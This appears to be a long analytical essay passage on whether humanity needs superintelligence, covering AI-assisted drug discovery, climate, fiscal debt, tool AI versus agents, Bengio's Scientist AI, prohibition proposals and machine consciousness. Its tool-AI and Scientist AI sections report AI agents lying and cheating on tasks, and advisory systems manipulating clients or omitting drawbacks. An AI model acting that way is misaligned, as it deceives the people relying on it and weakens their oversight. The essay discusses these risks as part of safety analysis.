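These are reasonable arguments, though hindsight makes them look stronger. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and finding the useful one might have required a lot of experiments as well as thought. Scientists who succeed once also get more money and better students, which helps them succeed again. But Amodei now has an example from his own company, Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced that it had used its model Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become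 frontier scientific researchers*. The same article reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that came out of Google DeepMind, has 17 candidate molecules in development.

AI has also made the early stages of drug design much faster. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* describes a project at Divergence Labs, which is trying to treat food allergies by removing an antibody called IgE from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in a month. In the first laboratory tests, three could bind to IgE and another 20 could detach it from the cells. Three of those 20 appeared to work better than the standard drug. Most of the treatments in Anthropic's projects are still experimental.

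In another of these projects, the founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, and went from an idea for treating two rare muscular dystrophies to promising results in mice in under 18 months. But the next stage, human trials, can't begin before the end of 2028, Inc. Russia reports. Paperwork may be easier to speed up. At the drug company Enveda, Claude wrote the first draft of a regulatory document in four hours, a job that used to take about three months.

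The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Peter Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

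The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent enthusiastic AI users. A longer list of hypotheses can also be useful if it gives scientists better ones to choose from. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes this as a selection problem, in which researchers have to weigh how plausible each idea is, what it would cost to test and how much they would learn. An AI that chose well could make each experiment more valuable even if the laboratory never ran more of them.

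Choosing well still takes an expert. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from the journal *Nature*. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in biochemistry, asked Google's Co-Scientist system for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, generated 108 strategies and rejected all but one. The remaining strategy was the opposite of what her laboratory had been trying, and a colleague said they had never thought of anything like it. But Pertl and the colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the target for the drug. When she repeated the request some weeks later and added the time and budget of a doctorate as limits, it found no viable hypothesis.

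Mathematics has moved faster because a computer can check a proof. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that other sciences will speed up at different rates, depending on how far each can remove its obstacles to checking results. Automated laboratories can already do some chemistry experiments. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate, and those on people harder still.

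Amodei replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If half of all patients with a disease survive for five years, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to reliably detect a drug that raises that share to 55%, but only about 40 to detect one that raises it to 80%. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs would therefore make trials smaller, and probably quicker.

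Safety testing is harder to shorten. To be 95% sure that a dangerous side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people and see no cases. If the side effect takes five years to appear, they also have to follow those patients for five years. Better computer models of the body might eventually replace some of this testing, but researchers would first have to check the models against real patients.

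Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until 11 months later. Decades of earlier research made the quick design possible, and a superintelligence might have done that research sooner. Once the pandemic had begun, though, it could have saved only about two days by designing the vaccine faster. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the vaccines in about two months, which would have saved far more time.

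Manufacturing and distribution took even longer. At the end of 2021, a year after the first approvals, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Hepatitis C is a more extreme case. Since 2013 doctors have had pills that cure nearly everyone who takes them for about three months, yet the World Health Organization estimates that about 50 million people still have the disease. Egypt had one of the world's highest infection rates until its government, without any help from advanced AI, negotiated a low price for the pills, screened most adults and treated about four million people.

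Still, premise 4 looks stronger for disease than for most other problems. More intelligence would very probably bring more cures, and the obstacles would mostly delay rather than prevent them.

### Climate change: inventions and power lines

Hassabis expected new technology, not collective action, to deal with climate change. The opposing view is that the technology already exists and that the difficulty is getting people to build it.

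The second view is right about most of the next decade's work. In 2021 the International Energy Agency estimated that nearly half the emissions cuts needed in 2050 would have to come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. By 2023 it had lowered that share to about 35%, and it expected the cuts needed by 2030 to come almost entirely from products already on sale. Solar panels, wind turbines, electric cars and heat pumps already work, but cheap ways to make clean steel and cement, or to fly long distances without fossil fuel, are much less developed.

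Getting something approved and built can take far longer than designing it. In 2006, developers proposed SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, but they did not get final federal approval until 2023. A superintelligent engineer might have designed the line much faster and still waited 17 years for approval. New designs can also be slow to replace existing equipment. A steelworks can run for decades, and its owners have little reason to replace it early unless a new one is cheap enough to justify scrapping the old one.

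But cheaper technology can make cooperation less necessary, and this is the best argument for Hassabis's view. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mainly because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable, so buyers did not need a climate treaty to persuade them. A machine that discovered how to make clean steel more cheaply than ordinary steel might do more to cut emissions than many international summits.

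Invention was only one reason solar panels became cheap, however. Governments in Germany, China and elsewhere subsidised them for years while they were still expensive, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as they made more. In this case, collective action helped to produce the technology that later made such action less necessary.

The need for cooperation is harder to avoid if people want to remove carbon dioxide from the air. By the laws of thermodynamics, separating a tonne of it from air takes at least about 120 kilowatt-hours, whatever the method. Removing ten billion tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of what people now emit, would need at least 1,200 terawatt-hours, or about 4% of the world's electricity. Present machines use many times the minimum, so a superintelligence would have much room to improve them. But the removal would benefit every country whether or not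 it had paid, so each would still prefer the others to pay.

### Government debt: what growth can and cannot pay for

Musk's claim that only AI and robots can solve the US national debt assumes they would grow the economy fast enough to make the debt manageable. This is partly reasonable, because a government's ability to carry debt depends on the size of the economy.

If a government borrows a fixed share d of national income every year, and the economy grows at a rate g (including inflation), the government's debt eventually settles at about d/g times national income. With a deficit of 6% and growth of 4%, debt settles at about 150% of national income. Cutting the deficit to 2% lowers that to 50%. If the deficit stays at 6% but growth rises to 6%, debt settles at 100%, roughly the present level in the United States.

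Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modelled how AI might change the federal budget over ten years. They start from an official projection that the debt will reach 175% of GDP by 2056. In their model, the kind of rise in productivity that happens once in a generation could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to about 2%. But AI could also affect the budget in five ways that an ordinary boom would not, or not as much:

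- People would live longer, so the government would pay more in pensions and health care for the old.
- More income would go to the owners of capital, who pay lower tax rates than workers do.
- Some workers would lose their jobs and need income support.
- Interest rates would rise, making the debt more expensive.
- An arms race in AI could increase defence spending.

Together these could cancel more than half of the improvement, leaving the deficit above 4% of GDP. The first item would be a triumph for medicine, which shows that a machine could solve one of humanity's problems and make another worse.

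The result depends most on how fast the economy grows. A deficit of 4.5% would be bearable while growth stayed at 5%, because the debt would settle at about 90% of national income. If the boom ended and growth fell back to 4%, the debt would head for more than 110%, and an ageing population would push it higher. Harris and colleagues conclude that AI can help a good deal but probably can't repair the budget by itself.

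Musk could reply that they modelled a good decade rather than a singularity. If machines did nearly all the work, the economy might grow fast enough to make today's debt trivial. But more than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from payroll and individual income taxes, which fall mostly on work. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have argued that AI that could do almost all work would erode this revenue, and that governments would have to tax other things, such as consumption and eventually the AI systems themselves. Congress would then have to pass large new taxes on powerful companies, when it has the debt because it finds much smaller tax rises too difficult.

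Musk is also wrong that nothing else could solve the debt problem. The US government went from a deficit of more than 4% of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of more than 2% in 2000 through higher taxes, limits on spending and a strong economy. An older population makes this harder to repeat, and voters may not want to try. But policymakers know how to raise taxes and cut spending, so the debt is a poor example of a problem beyond human intelligence.

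### Is the singularity an escape?

The science journalist John Horgan thinks such hopes distract people from those choices. In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), he argued that scientists understood the brain far too poorly to expect a singularity soon, and called the idea a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He told scientists and engineers to work on problems such as poverty, climate change and nuclear proliferation instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

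Part of this now looks wrong. Engineers have built very capable machines without first working out how the brain produces intelligence, and some of those machines are now helping to design drugs. The fact that people find a belief comforting is also no argument against it, since comforting beliefs can be true.

Even so, expecting AI to solve a problem can give people an excuse not to act on it now. A politician who expects AI to pay off the debt has a reason to put off an unpopular budget, and a government that expects a breakthrough in clean energy has a reason not to approve this year's power line. If the breakthrough doesn't come, or comes late, the delay will have made the problem worse. This argument is strongest for problems that already have a remedy people dislike.

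Defenders of the singularity can answer that Horgan views intelligence too narrowly. Persuading people, negotiating and designing institutions also take intelligence, so a superintelligence might be better at politics than any politician. MacAskill and Moorhouse list tools for "unprecedented levels of coordination" among the possible benefits of rapid progress.

Even much weaker AI has had some success at this. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had small groups of British people discuss political questions.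 Participants preferred an AI's summary of their common position to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

Both experiments dealt with people who were mistaken or had misunderstood one another, but many political disputes are about who bears the losses. A miner who opposes closing a coal mine may understand climate science and still not want to lose his job. If closing the mine costs him and his colleagues $1 billion and saves everyone else $3 billion, the others could pay them $2 billion and both groups would be better off. A superintelligence could find such bargains and monitor whether people kept to them.

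Getting anyone to pay would be harder. The people who benefit live in many countries, some are not yet born, and each would do best if somebody else provided the money. Cleverer advice wouldn't remove that temptation, and could make each side better at avoiding payment. The mine's owners would also have AI, and could use it to persuade voters to keep the mine open. Superintelligence might improve politics enormously if most people used it to reach agreements, but greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that they would.

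### Leaving problems for later

Some people conclude from this that if superintelligence is coming and will be far better than people at solving problems, people should concentrate on aligning it and leave everything else for later. Aligning it means making sure that it pursues the right goals. In their view, either people fail at alignment and lose control of the future, or they succeed and the machines deal with disease, climate change and other problems.

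In the ten-year drug programme, superintelligence would remove the four years of thinking and leave the other six. A company that starts today without superintelligence finishes in ten years, while one that waits finishes six years after superintelligence arrives. Waiting therefore gets the drug sooner only if superintelligence arrives within four years, or within nine if thinking took up 90% of the time. The case for deferring a problem is strongest when nearly all the work is thinking, but a company that starts now can always hand over whatever thinking remains when superintelligence arrives.

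The harm from waiting also matters. The technological slowdown in Jones's model is decades away and would be gradual, so people could reasonably leave much of that problem to machines they expect within 20 years. They can't leave preventing nuclear war to future machines, because no later invention would undo one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some problems can't wait for superintelligence. The simplest is that a problem may arrive first. For example, an AI might be able to help someone build a biological weapon before any AI can protect the world from one. Another reason is that early decisions set precedents. The first rules about who owns resources in space, or about what people owe to digital minds, might be very hard to change once powerful groups depend on them.

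Time lags are another reason. An international inspectorate needs staff, a budget and the trust of governments, and acquiring them could take ten years. A superintelligence that arrived in year nine could write an excellent plan for the inspectorate, but it couldn't give governments nine years of experience working together.

Good advice also would not give leaders more time to think about it. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions during the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if they had been forced to choose within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. In a crisis that moved ten times as fast, a president might receive perfect advice but have no time to judge whether to trust it.

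Work done now can also affect how useful superintelligence would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, and building tools for forecasting and negotiation before an intelligence explosion begins. They also want data centres spread across democratic countries, so that no small group controls access to the best machines. In medicine, the equivalent would be to build more drug factories and expand capacity for clinical trials. That would get drugs designed by superintelligence to patients sooner, and would still be useful for human-designed drugs if superintelligence never came.

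## Whether specialised or less autonomous systems would be enough

The AI systems that designed candidate drugs and weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories were far from superintelligent. Premise 5 is that this kind of help won't be enough, and that only the products of an intelligence explosion can prevent serious decline.

People who reject this premise usually want AI that is either narrower or less autonomous. These are separate properties. A program that trades shares without supervision is narrow but autonomous, while a model that only answers questions, on any subject, is broad but has little autonomy.

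### AlphaFold and the narrow approach

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts these shapes by computer.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It looks up similar sequences from other species, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. If one gets bulkier, the protein may work only if its neighbour gets smaller. AlphaFold uses these patterns to calculate a position for each atom, and it scores each part of the prediction from 0 to 100 for how far to trust it. In a 2020 competition, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was less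 than the width of an atom. Its makers have since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold usually predicts one fixed shape for a protein, though many proteins change shape, and it doesn't reliably predict the effect of a single mutation. A drug company also can't tell from a protein's shape whether a molecule that binds to it is safe, so long human trials are still needed.

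AlphaFold also needed unusually good data. It learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century, and anyone could check its predictions against newly determined shapes. Few problems have this much data and such a clear test, and no comparable dataset exists for preventing wars.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed using many bounded systems instead of one broad mind, an approach he called "comprehensive AI services". One service might translate languages, another design circuits, and another predict whether people would approve of a plan. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do any task people wanted done.

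To design a bridge, for example, one service could propose designs, a second could calculate the loads and a third could look for flaws, while engineers chose between the results. No part of the system would need a long-term goal, and the services could check one another. Drexler still expected people to build agents, but in his EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described them as products of the system rather than its core.

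This challenge to premise 5 is weaker than it looks. Drexler thinks that automating AI research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and the AI services he proposes would together outperform people at nearly everything, which makes them a superintelligence by the usual definition. If he is right, humanity can do without a superintelligent *agent*, but his proposal doesn't show that humanity can do without the explosion. He also concedes that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

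### Tools that only give advice

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2011. Gwern Branwen quotes his later explanation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim, then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation, then shows a person the best action, its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought even a system with general intelligence could work this way and would be much safer than an agent.

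One objection is that a tool's plan can be dangerous even if a person has to approve it. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary of the plan might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. People also check less as they come to trust a tool, like drivers who follow their satnav without looking at the road signs.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the most effective plan would have to consider everything its owner could use, including the tool itself. If a hospital manager asks how to shorten waiting times, for example, the best answer might well begin with letting the program run the appointments. That advice could be honest, and a manager who accepted it would turn the tool into an agent.

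Drexler answers the first problem by separating good advice from persuasive advice. If developers reward a system for what happens after it gives advice, they reward it for manipulating the client. They can instead reward it for correctly predicting what each option would lead to if the client chose it, which gives it no reason to favour any of them. But he admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing". The second problem is harder for a designer to remove, because the manager in the example may be right to hand over control.

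### Scientist AI

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has the most developed plan for a powerful AI without goals, which he, Cohen and colleagues called "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates explanations for what people have observed, and its inference machine uses those explanations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system could help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, or assist research into building superintelligence safely.

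Ordinary language models learn to write what a person would write, including lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would receive much the same text in a different form. If someone writes that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that this person made the claim. The system would then have to compare possible explanations for the claim, such as that the Earth is flat or that the writer belongs to a group with false beliefs. Users could later ask what shape the Earth is, rather than what people say about it.

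The training would reward the system only for explaining data it already has, never for the effects of its answers, because rewarding effects might teach it to influence the world. A forecaster rewarded for future accuracy could do well by making events more predictable, for example by predicting an election winner so convincingly that people vote for that candidate. Bengio blames rewards based on effects for much of the recent misbehaviour of AI agents. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he argues that training by trial and error makes systems behave as if they were still pursuing rewards, sometimes by cheating on their tasks.

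Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to calculate how likely such training is to produce a dangerous system anyway. They proved that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If a huge number of randomly generated predictors were sorted by how well they meet the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones at any level. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

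The inequality is only useful if both numbers are small. Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and chance is very unlikely to produce them. They argue that C is limited because nothing in the training rewards harmful consequences. These arguments are plausible, but they don't measure R or C. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if some feature is correlated with both danger and a good training score.

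LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is the non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI.

By late 2026, LawZero had published research papers but no Scientist AI model. The safety paper specifies what data preparation must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it. In September, the Canadian and German governments provided 300 million Canadian dollars for staff and computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks other systems' actions if they seem too likely to cause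 harm.

Bengio's plan, the leading alternative to building agents, has also changed and now includes building safer agents. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the next step after the guardrail is an agent built from the same predictor, because the world is demanding agents.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

Gwern Branwen predicted this demand, arguing that agents are worth more money because people want results, not advice, and because a person who has to approve each action slows the system down, for example in high-speed share trading. People can also introduce mistakes. In a form of chess where human players worked with computers, players were increasingly losing through their own errors by about 2007.

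His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because choosing what to learn from is a kind of action. For example, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. He adds that an agent can always match a tool by only answering questions, if it has learned when to hold back. However, recent agents have often failed to hold back.

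But a predictor can get much of the same benefit without acting. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it could calculate how much each possible experiment would teach us. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is. For another experiment, the chances are 60% and 40%. By the standard measure of information, the first experiment is about 18 times as informative. The predictor can recommend it, and a scientist can decide whether to run it.

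The argument about speed is right for share trading but matters much less for most of the problems behind decline. If a drug takes six years to test, a scientist who spends a week reviewing the tool's advice adds about 0.3% to the time. Gwern gives good reasons to expect companies to build agents, as they have, but this doesn't settle whether tools would be good enough.

### How good would the tools have to be?

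In a rough calculation with Jones's model, technology can reach at most 1.59 times today's level if the population, and with it the supply of researchers, falls by 1% a year and the other values are as before. A tool that made every researcher ten times as productive, but never improved, would raise that ceiling to about 3.1 times today's level.

Tools that kept improving could remove the ceiling. To keep technology growing by 1% a year while the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, each researcher would have to become about 4% more productive every year. Productivity would then double roughly every 18 years, far more slowly than in an intelligence explosion.

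Tools can't keep raising productivity indefinitely if people always have to do part of the work. If people must do a tenth of it, tools can never make them more than ten times as productive, and with productivity growing 4% a year they would reach that limit in just under 60 years. After that, either births would have to recover or machines would have to take over the last tenth and run whole research projects, which would make them agents. These agents would need to be only as good as ordinary researchers.

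Machines that can do all research can also do AI research, which might set off an intelligence explosion. A society that wanted machine researchers without an explosion might have to let them work on medicine and materials while restricting their work on AI. This is possible in principle, though AI companies are already using their systems for AI research.

### General models and the October mathematics papers

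General training has repeatedly beaten specialised design, which weakens the case for relying on narrow systems. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased general model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project's *...and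 the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reported that about 45% of the papers had computer-checkable proof code.

A machine can evidently now do original mathematics without being built for the subject. The result is weaker evidence of what general models can do in fields such as protein folding, where a model needs experimental data that reading and reasoning can't replace. General models can also use specialised ones, so the two may be more useful together.

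The release supports the case for tool AI much more strongly. OpenAI asked questions, the model produced proofs, and mathematicians and computers could check them. People used the model as a tool, though it may have planned extensively while working on a proof and so may not have worked like one internally. It needed general ability to solve problems that experts had failed to, but it didn't need control of a laboratory, a company, a government or anything else outside the conversation.

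### Prohibiting superintelligence and keeping the rest

Some people want to write this division into law. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable at its task but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but does only one job. Aguirre would allow systems strong in one or two of these properties, with stricter rules for riskier combinations, but would stop companies from building systems strong in all three.

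His main proposal is to limit computing power, which is easier to measure than intelligence. He proposed caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. A computer running at the second cap would take almost four months to perform 10^27 operations.

The much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which his institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Bengio and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did more than 100,000 others. Because the prohibition is conditional, even someone who thinks humanity will need superintelligence by 2100 could sign it.

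Few people want to give up advanced AI forever. In a January 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, H.F. asked why humanity shouldn't do without it for 10,000 years or more, and noted that most people in that community thought this would be undesirable. Within days, H.F. also came to doubt that a permanent halt was realistic.

The strongest objection to a prohibition is that nobody knows exactly where to draw the line or how to enforce it. A short program can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could do this with Scientist AI. A law would therefore have to control how people use a model as well as how they build it. Developers also don't fully control how agentic a model becomes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to behave more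 like agents as companies train them to be more effective.

A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If efficiency keeps improving about 2.5-fold a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more harmless uses.

Defenders of a prohibition can reply that laws often set limits where there is no natural boundary. Regulators treat uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched, though nothing special happens at 20%, and inspectors enforce limits based on such figures. However, inspectors can measure enrichment precisely, while there is no agreed measure of autonomy or generality. Advanced chips are the best thing to monitor instead, because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. The United States and China could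 probably stop the largest training runs for some years if both wanted to. Stopping superintelligence permanently would be much harder, so someone may build it anyway, but that wouldn't show that humanity needs it.

Specialised or less autonomous AI could also be dangerous. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, George Dvorsky argues that many narrow systems competing for resources could be catastrophic. The novelist Ramez Naam, who expects great progress without a singularity, replies that a technology can also help people defend themselves against the risks it creates. Cheap genetic sequencing might help a terrorist design a virus, but it also helps doctors identify a new virus quickly.

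### Doing without advanced AI

Some remedies need no advanced AI. Better institutions, for example, can make existing researchers more effective. In March 2020 British doctors began the RECOVERY trial, which tested several COVID-19 treatments at once with simple paperwork. Within about 100 days it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap and familiar steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

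Countries could also find more researchers among people who now miss the chance to become one. *Invisible Geniuses* (Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé, 2020) found that International Mathematical Olympiad contestants from low-income countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than equally high scorers from rich countries. Scholarships and easier migration might recover some of that lost work.

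Human enhancement is the closest substitute for superintelligence, and Good once considered it as a fallback, but its prospects are modest so far. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic predictors of the time would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictors could increase the gain, but the child would still need about 25 years to become a researcher.

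### The least that might work

Premise 5 is therefore weak for most forms of decline. It is strongest for a population that never stops shrinking, but even that case requires only machines as good as ordinary researchers. The remedies below are the least powerful that might work, and more powerful ones could work faster or more reliably.

| Source of decline | Least powerful remedy that might meet it | Main doubt |
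|---|---|---|
| New ideas get harder to find | More researchers, helped by specialised AI and tools | The supply of untapped talent is finite |
| Firms don't use good ideas | More competition and better financing | Nobody has firmly identified the cause |
| Fewer people, so fewer researchers | Higher birth rates or, failing that, machines that match ordinary researchers | Family policies have achieved little, and such machines could start an explosion |
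| Institutions become too complex | Simpler administration | People who benefit from the present rules resist |
| Countries won't cooperate on shared problems | Treaties, and cheaper technology that reduces the need for them | Each country gains by leaving the cost to others |
| Test scores fall | Better schooling and other changes to children's environment | Researchers don't know which changes would work |
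| Nuclear war | Arms control and more time for leaders to decide | It requires the cooperation of rivals |
| Engineered plagues | Early detection, protective equipment and faster vaccines, helped by specialised AI | Attackers may improve faster than defenders |

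## Whether helpful systems must be self-aware

Some of these remedies depend on machines that do research at least as well as ordinary people, and some critics doubt that a machine could do this unless it were self-aware. If research required consciousness and computers could never be conscious, an intelligence explosion could not happen and machines could not provide these remedies. If computers could be conscious, people might solve their own problems by creating millions of minds that can suffer.

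But people use "self-aware" for at least four different things, and only some of them help a machine to solve problems.

### Four kinds of self-awareness

Suppose a company asks an AI system for advice on testing a new heart drug. The system recommends what dose to give and how many patients to enroll, then follows the results and suggests when to stop the trial.

The adviser would have *phenomenal consciousness* if it had subjective experiences, such as feeling alarm when a patient's heartbeat became irregular. The company needs the adviser to notice the irregular heartbeat and warn a doctor. The feeling would be useful only if the adviser couldn't do those things without it.

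The system would *know what it knows* if its confidence matched how often it was right. Of the drugs it gives a 70% chance of working, about 70% should work. Researchers call this calibration, and the company relies on it when deciding whether a trial is worth the money.

The adviser would have *access to its own internal states* if it could accurately report what was happening inside it, an ability researchers call introspection. If it recommends a lower dose for patients over 75 and gives their weaker kidneys as the reason, a doctor would like to know whether that was the actual reason or whether the system had copied the dose from an older trial.

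An AI medical adviser would *know its situation* if it had correct information about where it was running and what its actions could affect, including whether the patients were real and whether a doctor would check its orders. If it mistook real patients for invented ones, it might try a dangerous dose to see what happened.

Calibration, introspection and knowledge of the situation all draw on a self-model, which is information about itself that a system holds and uses. A self-model doesn't imply experience. A phone that shows its battery is at 12% has a very simple self-model.

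### Does intelligence need experience?

The argument that helpful systems must be self-aware is roughly that solving unfamiliar problems requires understanding, understanding requires conscious experience or a living body, and computers have neither.

The mathematician Roger Penrose gave the most exact version of the argument that some thinking requires consciousness in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so her mind can't just be following those rules, and he attributed her insight to consciousness. The usual reply is that she knows the statement is true only if she knows the rules are consistent, and she may have no way of knowing that if the rules are those of her own mind.

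In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people cope with the world through bodily skills and a sense of what matters, neither of which anyone could write down as rules. This was a good criticism of the AI of the time, which programmers built largely from explicit rules. It is much weaker against systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to write the rules down.

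A simpler version of the argument would be that an adviser that has never felt sick might underrate nausea as a side effect. Never having felt sick would be a handicap if the adviser had no other way to learn how bad nausea is, but it can read patients' descriptions and count how many patients stop taking the drug. A doctor who has never had a heart attack relies on the same kinds of evidence.

OpenAI's October mathematics papers also count against the argument, since they contain original proofs produced by a computer. A defender could reply that the model must have been conscious, but then its developers produced consciousness without aiming for it, and the need for consciousness is no obstacle to building useful machines.

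In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, the best-known current defender of a biological view of consciousness, rejects the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough to produce experience. He argues that the same program can run on many different computers, but a brain has no such division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire to clear waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon part that did everything they do would need a metabolism too. An algorithm also stays the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, while a living cell has to resist decay continuously.

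These are reasons to doubt that consciousness is just computation, but they don't establish that it requires life. Seth gave the academic version of the argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

Seth treats intelligence as mainly about doing things and consciousness as mainly about being, and he doesn't claim that intelligence requires consciousness. He attributes our habit of assuming that they go together to human psychology. He points out that nobody he knows of has called AlphaFold conscious, although its internal workings are rather similar to a language model's. If he is right, the machines that help humanity will probably be intelligent without being conscious.

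If he is right that neurons can't be separated from their biology, copying a brain accurately may be a much harder route to machine intelligence than Chalmers expected. This doesn't affect machine learning, which has never needed such a copy.

Like Chalmers, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon were concerned with what machines do, not what they feel. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), they wrote that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and gave chess programs as an example. Chess is only one task, so the example can't show that *every* intellectual task is possible without experience. But a critic who thinks some tasks require experience has to name one and explain why a machine that felt nothing would fail at it.

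### Looking for signs of consciousness

Researchers can't directly observe whether a machine is conscious, so Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues started from scientific theories of consciousness and asked what a conscious system would contain if each were true. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), their 2023 report drew 14 indicators from these theories. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so a similar shared workspace in an AI system would be an indicator. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system that had the indicators.

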